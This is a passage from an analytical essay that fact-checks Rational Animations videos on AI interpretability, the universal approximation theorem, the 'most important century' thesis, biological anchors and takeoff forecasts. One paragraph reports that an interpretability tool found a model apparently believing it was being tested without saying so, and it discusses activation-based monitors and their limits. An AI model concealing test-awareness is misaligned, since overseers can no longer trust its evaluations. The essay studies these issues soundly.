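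Others are less optimistic. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks Cammarata's essay is little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which studies the theory of alignment, says researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. These views are compatible with Cammarata's figures, because someone could describe most neurons individually and still not know how billions of connections produce an answer.

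This problem gets worse as models grow. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argue that neurons are sparse, meaning only a few matter for any particular word. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested this on 23 models by switching off the weaker neurons until predictions became slightly worse. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

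Researchers also risk finding patterns that mean nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that several popular methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that seemed to find emotional responses in a dead fish. *Feature Visualization* had reported a milder version of the problem, that random combinations of neurons often looked meaningful, though less often than single neurons did. Researchers therefore need to compare a high interpretability score with the scores of random networks or random combinations of neurons.

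### Go, and what a model "thinks is true"

Near the start of the video, the narrator says that we didn't teach AIs to play chess, Go and Atari games by showing them human experts. This is true of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017 and which learned by playing against themselves. But the original AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved through self-play. The narrator's broader point still holds, because the later systems found strong strategies without human examples.

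A claim near the end is more misleading. The narrator says that researchers can ask a language model a question, read off what it "thinks is true" from the inside, and often get a more accurate answer than the model's own output. This matches a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and colleagues, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They turned each question into two opposite statements, such as "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no". They then trained a simple classifier on the model's activations to make this quantity small:

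(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities the classifier gives to the two statements. The first part makes them add up to 1, and the second discourages the classifier from giving both a probability of one half. Training does not use the correct answers. Across six models and ten sets of questions, this method was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' ordinary answers.

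But many things other than truth fit the formula. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" to every question containing the word "banana" and "no" to every other question. Its two probabilities are always 1 and 0, so it gets a perfect score. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved this in general in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023). In their experiments, the method sometimes picked out an irrelevant word they had added, or the opinion of a character in the text.

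Burns and colleagues published their paper about six months before the video. They found useful information inside language models, but calling that information the models' beliefs requires a further assumption. The narrator's next remark, that language models "aren't telling us what they know", relies on the same assumption.

### The universal approximation theorem

The May 2025 video made with ControlAI contains a more basic error. The narrator says that AI training draws on principles of computation which suggest that a large enough model could do any intellectual task humans can, while the universal approximation theorem appears on screen. The theorem isn't in the published script.

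The theorem is about functions, which are rules that turn inputs into outputs. In a common version, F is any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and ε is any error above zero, however small. There is then a network N with a single layer of neurons between its input and output such that:

|N(x) − F(x)| < ε for every input x in the range

The neurons can use any of the usual fixed functions that isn't a polynomial. The network may need an enormous number of neurons.

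Polynomials and lookup tables have the same property, so it is less impressive than it sounds. A lookup table can divide the range of inputs into tiny boxes and store one answer for each. Because F is continuous, small enough boxes make the error as small as one likes. Nobody thinks this shows that a big enough table is a promising route to human-level intelligence.

One problem is the size of the table. A small black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and dividing each one into just ten levels gives 10⁷⁸⁴ boxes. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that the theorem's general guarantee for neural networks also requires a number of neurons that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The theorem can't explain why a network of practical size recognises handwritten digits, let alone why one might do all human intellectual work.

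The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find suitable weights from a limited set of examples, only that such weights exist. It doesn't show whether a network that does well on those examples will do well on new ones, which matters far more for general ability.

The commenter suggested a better argument, which is that a neural network can efficiently imitate anything a computer can do efficiently. If human thinking is that kind of computation, a network of reasonable size could in principle do it, though training might not find the right network. The video's claim about large models may well be true, but the theorem isn't a good reason to believe it.

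The first critic called it dishonest to show the theorem. Another reader agreed that the argument was invalid but thought the makers might be confused, since many people in machine learning make the same mistake. The critic then withdrew the word "dishonest". Much later, Ascani wrote that the criticism seemed broadly correct. He added that the script's main author had disagreed when he last asked in May, but didn't explain why.

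### From complete explanations to practical tools

The interpretability video compares neural networks with living things, which scientists came to understand better by studying individual cells. Leading research teams have become less committed to studying networks in this way. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to solving specific safety problems.

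Anthropic's team has made a similar change, which Lindsey (2026) explained on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less by reading it. Investigators also need to find out why models have misbehaved, including in cyberattacks on real people and systems.

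*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the newer tools, which translates a model's activations into ordinary language. The researchers trained one model to describe the activations in words and a second to reconstruct them from the description. When they used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. This is close to what the narrator promised in 2024, but the tool has a similar weakness. The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers had to check their findings with other methods. Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

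## What does the "Most Important Century" video argue, and how has it aged?

How urgent it is to fix an AI's wrong goals or understand a model's internals depends on when powerful AI will arrive and how much it will change the world. Rational Animations' main attempt to answer both questions is *Everything might change forever this century (or we'll go extinct)* (2022), which adapts a series of essays by Karnofsky.

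*The most important century: the animation*, Matthew Barnett's 2022 post of the script, credits him with most of the text and Ajeya Cotra with several paragraphs. Karnofsky reviewed the script and suggested changes.

Barnett was a less obvious choice than the other two, who worked for the channel's largest funder. In March 2022 he had criticised Karnofsky for overstating the evidence that transformative AI would arrive this century. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky responded in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, but conceded little. Barnett's doubts may explain why the script has so many caveats.

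### What the script kept and dropped

The video keeps Karnofsky's main argument. Economic growth has sped up over the long run because more people had more ideas, and those ideas supported more people. A machine that copied people would restart this loop. AI could be that machine, and it may well arrive this century. The video also keeps his ending, where he calls for vigilance rather than any particular action.

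The studio doesn't list the material Barnett added, but the passages on Adam Smith and Thomas Malthus seem to be his. Smith thought in 1763 that slavery would almost certainly never disappear entirely, and Malthus expected England's growing population to end in famine. Both extrapolated from the past just as the industrial revolution was making it a poor guide. The examples are good, but they are easy to pick in hindsight, and someone in 1972 who expected 2022 to look fairly familiar would have been right.

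The biggest omission is digital people, which Karnofsky describes in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* as a possible key to the whole transition. These would be conscious people made of software, whom a computer could copy, reset or run at different speeds. The script goes straight from the copying machine to AI, which makes the video easier to believe but loses an important step. Karnofsky argues in *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"* that advanced AI could lead to a civilisation that locks in its values for billions of years. Without that permanence, this century could be extremely eventful and still not be the most important one.

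The script also leaves out the argument of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On* that today's growth can't last. If the economy grows by 2% a year, after 8,200 years it will be

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰

times its present size. The galaxy probably has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as big as today's. Some readers objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more matter, and Karnofsky, in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*, defended the claim against them. The calculation matters because many people treat steady growth as the safe default. In the video, the narrator mentions physical limits only as a reason why the economy can't become infinite.

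### The pile of gold

To explain how growth can speed up, the narrator describes a pile of gold that starts the day with one piece. After t hours, its size is:

Y = 24 / (24 − t)

| Time | t | Pieces of gold | Time until the pile doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 0 | 24/24 = 1 | 12 hours |
| Noon | 12 | 24/12 = 2 | 6 hours |
| 6 pm | 18 | 24/6 = 4 | 3 hours |
| 9 pm | 21 | 24/3 = 8 | 1.5 hours |
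| 10:30 pm | 22.5 | 24/1.5 = 16 | 45 minutes |

Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many of them fit into one day, and the formula divides by zero at the following midnight. This growth is hyperbolic, whereas exponential growth has a fixed doubling time. A pile that doubled every 12 hours would have only four pieces by the end of the day.

An economy could behave like the gold under two assumptions. The first is that the population rises in line with output. The second is that each person has the same chance of coming up with an idea that raises output by a fixed percentage. A larger economy then has more people having ideas, so it grows faster in percentage terms:

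growth rate of Y = c × Y

For the gold pile, c is 1/24. If people stop having more children as they get richer, the number of people having ideas levels off. The growth rate then levels off too, which gives ordinary exponential growth.

Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* gives an example with food. Two people have two units of food, and each has an idea that doubles production, which gives eight units. These feed eight people, who have eight weaker ideas. Each of these multiplies production by only 1.5, but together they still raise it to about 205 units (8 × 1.5⁸). Karnofsky adds in a footnote that more people speed up progress only if the population grows faster than ideas become harder to find. The video doesn't mention this condition, which a sceptic could reasonably question first.

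### A machine that copies people

In rich countries, more output stopped leading to more children. Karnofsky dates this change to a couple of hundred years ago, but the narrator points to the 1960s, when world population growth peaked. The narrator's date fits the world economy better, because its growth was still speeding up in the mid-twentieth century.

The duplicator is a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*. One person walks in and two identical people walk out, with the same memories and skills. A country could copy its best scientists instead of spending decades raising and educating new ones.

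Karnofsky works through an example economy of 100 people who each make one unit of goods a year. Ten units pay for one copy of a person, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% in the first year. The next year, 110 people make 1.05 units each, or 115.5 units. The copies have ideas too, so growth speeds up until the numbers become too large for the spreadsheet. When Karnofsky made the population grow at a steady exponential rate instead, the spreadsheet could run for about 1,000 simulated years. Karnofsky thinks a real duplicator could make the economy double every year or even every month until it reached physical limits.

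AI could take the place of the duplicator because people can copy software cheaply. But the comparison works fully only if AI can do nearly everything a human worker does. A duplicator that copied people's ability to write code but not to run a laboratory would still leave the world short of people to run laboratories.

### Does history show this kind of growth?

In 2020, David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic function to estimates of world output, and the curve reached infinity in about 2047. The narrator tells viewers not to take the date too seriously, because resources are limited and very old economic data are unreliable. Growth might also continue at its present rate, or civilisation might collapse.

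The world economy is already falling behind the simplest hyperbolic curve, in which the growth rate is 1 divided by the number of years left before the end date. With an end date of 2047, the economy would grow by about 5% in 2026, 10% in 2037 and 50% in 2045. The narrator puts recent world growth at 2–4% a year. Roodman's model is more complicated and allows for random shocks.

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford, made a more basic objection in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). Estimates of output thousands of years ago are largely guesswork, so a smooth curve through them partly reflects the guesses. Garfinkel thought the data fitted a different pattern about as well, with slow growth for most of history and a jump during the industrial revolution. If that jump was a one-off, the past gives little reason to expect another.

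Karnofsky acknowledges that this debate is open, but believes there is a case for explosive growth this century either way. That seems right, because an AI that could replace researchers would matter whatever ancient growth rates were. But then the argument depends mostly on the claim about AI, and less on the dramatic historical graphs than a viewer might think. The narrator also says that in 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed hyperbolic growth as the best fit to long-run economic data, but Kremer's paper was mainly about population.

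### Biological anchors

When might such an AI arrive? Cotra's method, biological anchors, estimates how much computation it would take to train one and when somebody could afford that much. In simplified form:

training computation = computation per second × seconds of experience

For the first number, Cotra starts with a common estimate that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. She guesses that current algorithms are about a tenth as efficient as the brain, so the model would need about 10¹⁶.

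The second number is much harder to estimate. At one extreme, AI would learn as efficiently as a child and need about 20 years of experience, or 6 × 10⁸ seconds. At the other, it would be as inefficient as evolution, and the narrator gives hundreds of trillions of lifetimes. Taking 300 trillion gives:

| | Operations needed for training |
|---|---|
| Learning like a child | 10¹⁶ × 6 × 10⁸ ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ |
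| Learning like evolution | 6 × 10²⁴ × 3 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁹ |

Cotra thinks both extremes are unlikely and spreads the probability over several possibilities, most of them between the two. The forecast also depends on how quickly computation gets cheaper, how quickly algorithms improve, and how much developers will spend. The result is a 50% chance that training the relevant AI will be affordable by 2052.

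Small changes in the assumptions can move this date a lot. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it takes about eight years to fall to a tenth. Barnett pointed out that the halving time had recently been closer to 3.5 years, and at that rate the same fall takes almost twelve years. Karnofsky replied that a more conservative version of the analysis had used 3.5 years and limited how far hardware could improve, but still gave about a 50% chance by 2100.

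Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that engineers don't build brains, so the amount of computation a brain uses is a poor guide to how much a very different machine will need. He also noted that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar method in 1988 and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. The video's narrator mentions Moravec's later work as a precedent for Cotra's method but doesn't say how the earlier forecast turned out.

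The narrator treats Cotra's forecast as a rough upper limit on when AI will arrive, since it will come sooner if someone finds a better method than today's. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repeated this argument, another reader pointed out that the better method has to arrive before the predicted date. If today's methods can't produce such AI at any scale and nobody finds a replacement, there is no upper limit.

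### The wrong question from the survey

The narrator supports Cotra's date with a 2016 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The video gives 2061 as the experts' median estimate of when machines could do the work of "any occupation" better and at lower cost than people.

That wording belongs to a different survey question. The survey asked some researchers when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. It asked others about every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2138. The narrator also gives a late date, 2136, for automating all human labour, but presents it as the answer to a separate question, so viewers hear the same question twice with answers 75 years apart.

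It was probably an honest mix-up, because Barnett knew about the later date and had used it to argue against Karnofsky a few months earlier. Karnofsky replied that only a subset of the researchers had given that date. This is a weak defence, since the survey assigned its questions at random.

The two answers are inconsistent. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a larger survey of 2,778 researchers, put the dates at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Both dates had moved earlier but were still 69 years apart. The surveys are good evidence that researchers take advanced AI seriously, but they don't reliably predict when it will arrive.

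### Would this be the most important century?

The philosopher William MacAskill doubted the "most important" part in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020). If civilisation lasts for 10,000 centuries, someone who hasn't yet looked at any evidence might give each century a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the most influential. To reach even odds that it is ours, they would need evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill also expected later generations to know more and so to have better opportunities to do good.

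Karnofsky answers in his summary of the series, *The "most important century" blog post series*, that our position is extraordinary on any plausible view. Even if people don't start to spread through the galaxy for another 100,000 years, we are among the first of an enormous number of people. This is a good reason not to treat all centuries alike, but it only supports the claim that our era is important, and an era of 100,000 years contains a thousand centuries. To single out this century, Karnofsky still needs the forecasts about AI and the claim that its effects will be permanent.

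Another forum reader similarly responded to Karnofsky's series that even if AI causes a revolution as big as the industrial one, several more might follow before civilisation stabilises. MacAskill has since moved closer to Karnofsky's view of AI. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade.

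Some viewers had more practical complaints. One wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the video didn't explain how people and governments would react, why today's methods should lead to general AI, or what anyone should do differently if this were only the 17th most important century. A defender replied to the last point that donors should spend their money now rather than invest it for later. The critic objected that nobody can know how much a future emergency will cost.

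They also disagreed about the AI of 2022. The critic found the psychologist Gary Marcus's examples of AI failures convincing. The defender asked why a system that could write 30 lines of code should stop short of writing 10,000, and has turned out to be right about code.

### A forecast with the economy built in

In 2025 the channel covered a newer model by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, in a video with Allen Liu as the main scriptwriter. Davidson asks when AI will be able to automate all the mental work people do today, and how long it will take to get there once AI can automate 20% of it. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the website Epoch AI built so that anyone can change the model's assumptions.

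The main quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Liu and Writer report Davidson's central estimate that going from 20% to 100% automation takes 10,000 times more effective compute, with a range from 10 times to 100 million times. Full automation would need about 10³⁶ operations with 2022 algorithms, give or take a factor of 1,000.

Biological anchors largely treats AI progress as something that happens to the economy. In Davidson's model, better AI attracts investment and helps to design better chips and algorithms, which lead to better AI. A computer runs the model many times with different assumptions and collects the results:

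| | 10% of runs | Median | 10% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all mental work | before 2030 | 2043 | after 2100 |
| Time from 20% to 100% | under 10 months | about 3 years | over 12 years |

The narrator then says it is very hard to find realistic assumptions that don't lead to such AI by around 2060. This doesn't fit well with the first row of the table, where one run in ten takes until after 2100. The narrator is more careful about the model's largest assumption, that today's approach to AI can produce such AI at all. If it can't, no amount of computation will be enough.

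Davidson's model also helps to explain why very capable AI might have little effect on the economy at first. It uses a formula that economists call a CES production function. A simple version divides work into two equal parts, one for AI (A) and one for humans (H):

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

ρ measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. Suppose ρ is −1, so the two kinds replace each other poorly, and A, H and Y all start at 1. If AI then becomes 100 times more productive at its half, Y = 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. Output doesn't quite double, because the human half limits it. If the freed workers move into that half, output rises further, but growth becomes explosive only once AI can do nearly all of the work.

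### The forecasts in late 2026

In August 2022, days after the video came out, Cotra published a new personal median forecast for transformative AI of about 2040, a decade earlier than the previous forecast of about 2050.

The original forecast now looks slow partly because algorithms improved faster than it assumed. Cotra's report assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But the most optimistic anchor has failed. By Epoch AI's estimate, GPT-4's training in 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the child-like figure above, and GPT-4 could not automate science.

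In 2022, the narrator ended a list of AI achievements with "rudimentary poetry and fiction" and included proving new mathematical theorems among the things a future general AI would do. AI now proves new theorems. Developers can also run many copies of a capable model on one problem, which is close to what Karnofsky imagined for the duplicator.

The economy hasn't taken off, though. US output per hour is still growing at close to its long-run average of about 2.1% a year, a rate at which it would double in 33 years. Slides on Davidson's model, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, distinguish how fast AI improves from how fast its impact grows. So far, the first has been much faster.

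This doesn't refute the video, because in its argument, explosive growth comes only after AI can replace nearly all human labour. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can produce new ideas, which many people doubted in 2022, but they don't confirm the whole argument. It is still unknown whether those ideas will feed back into faster growth, as new ideas did in Karnofsky's food example.
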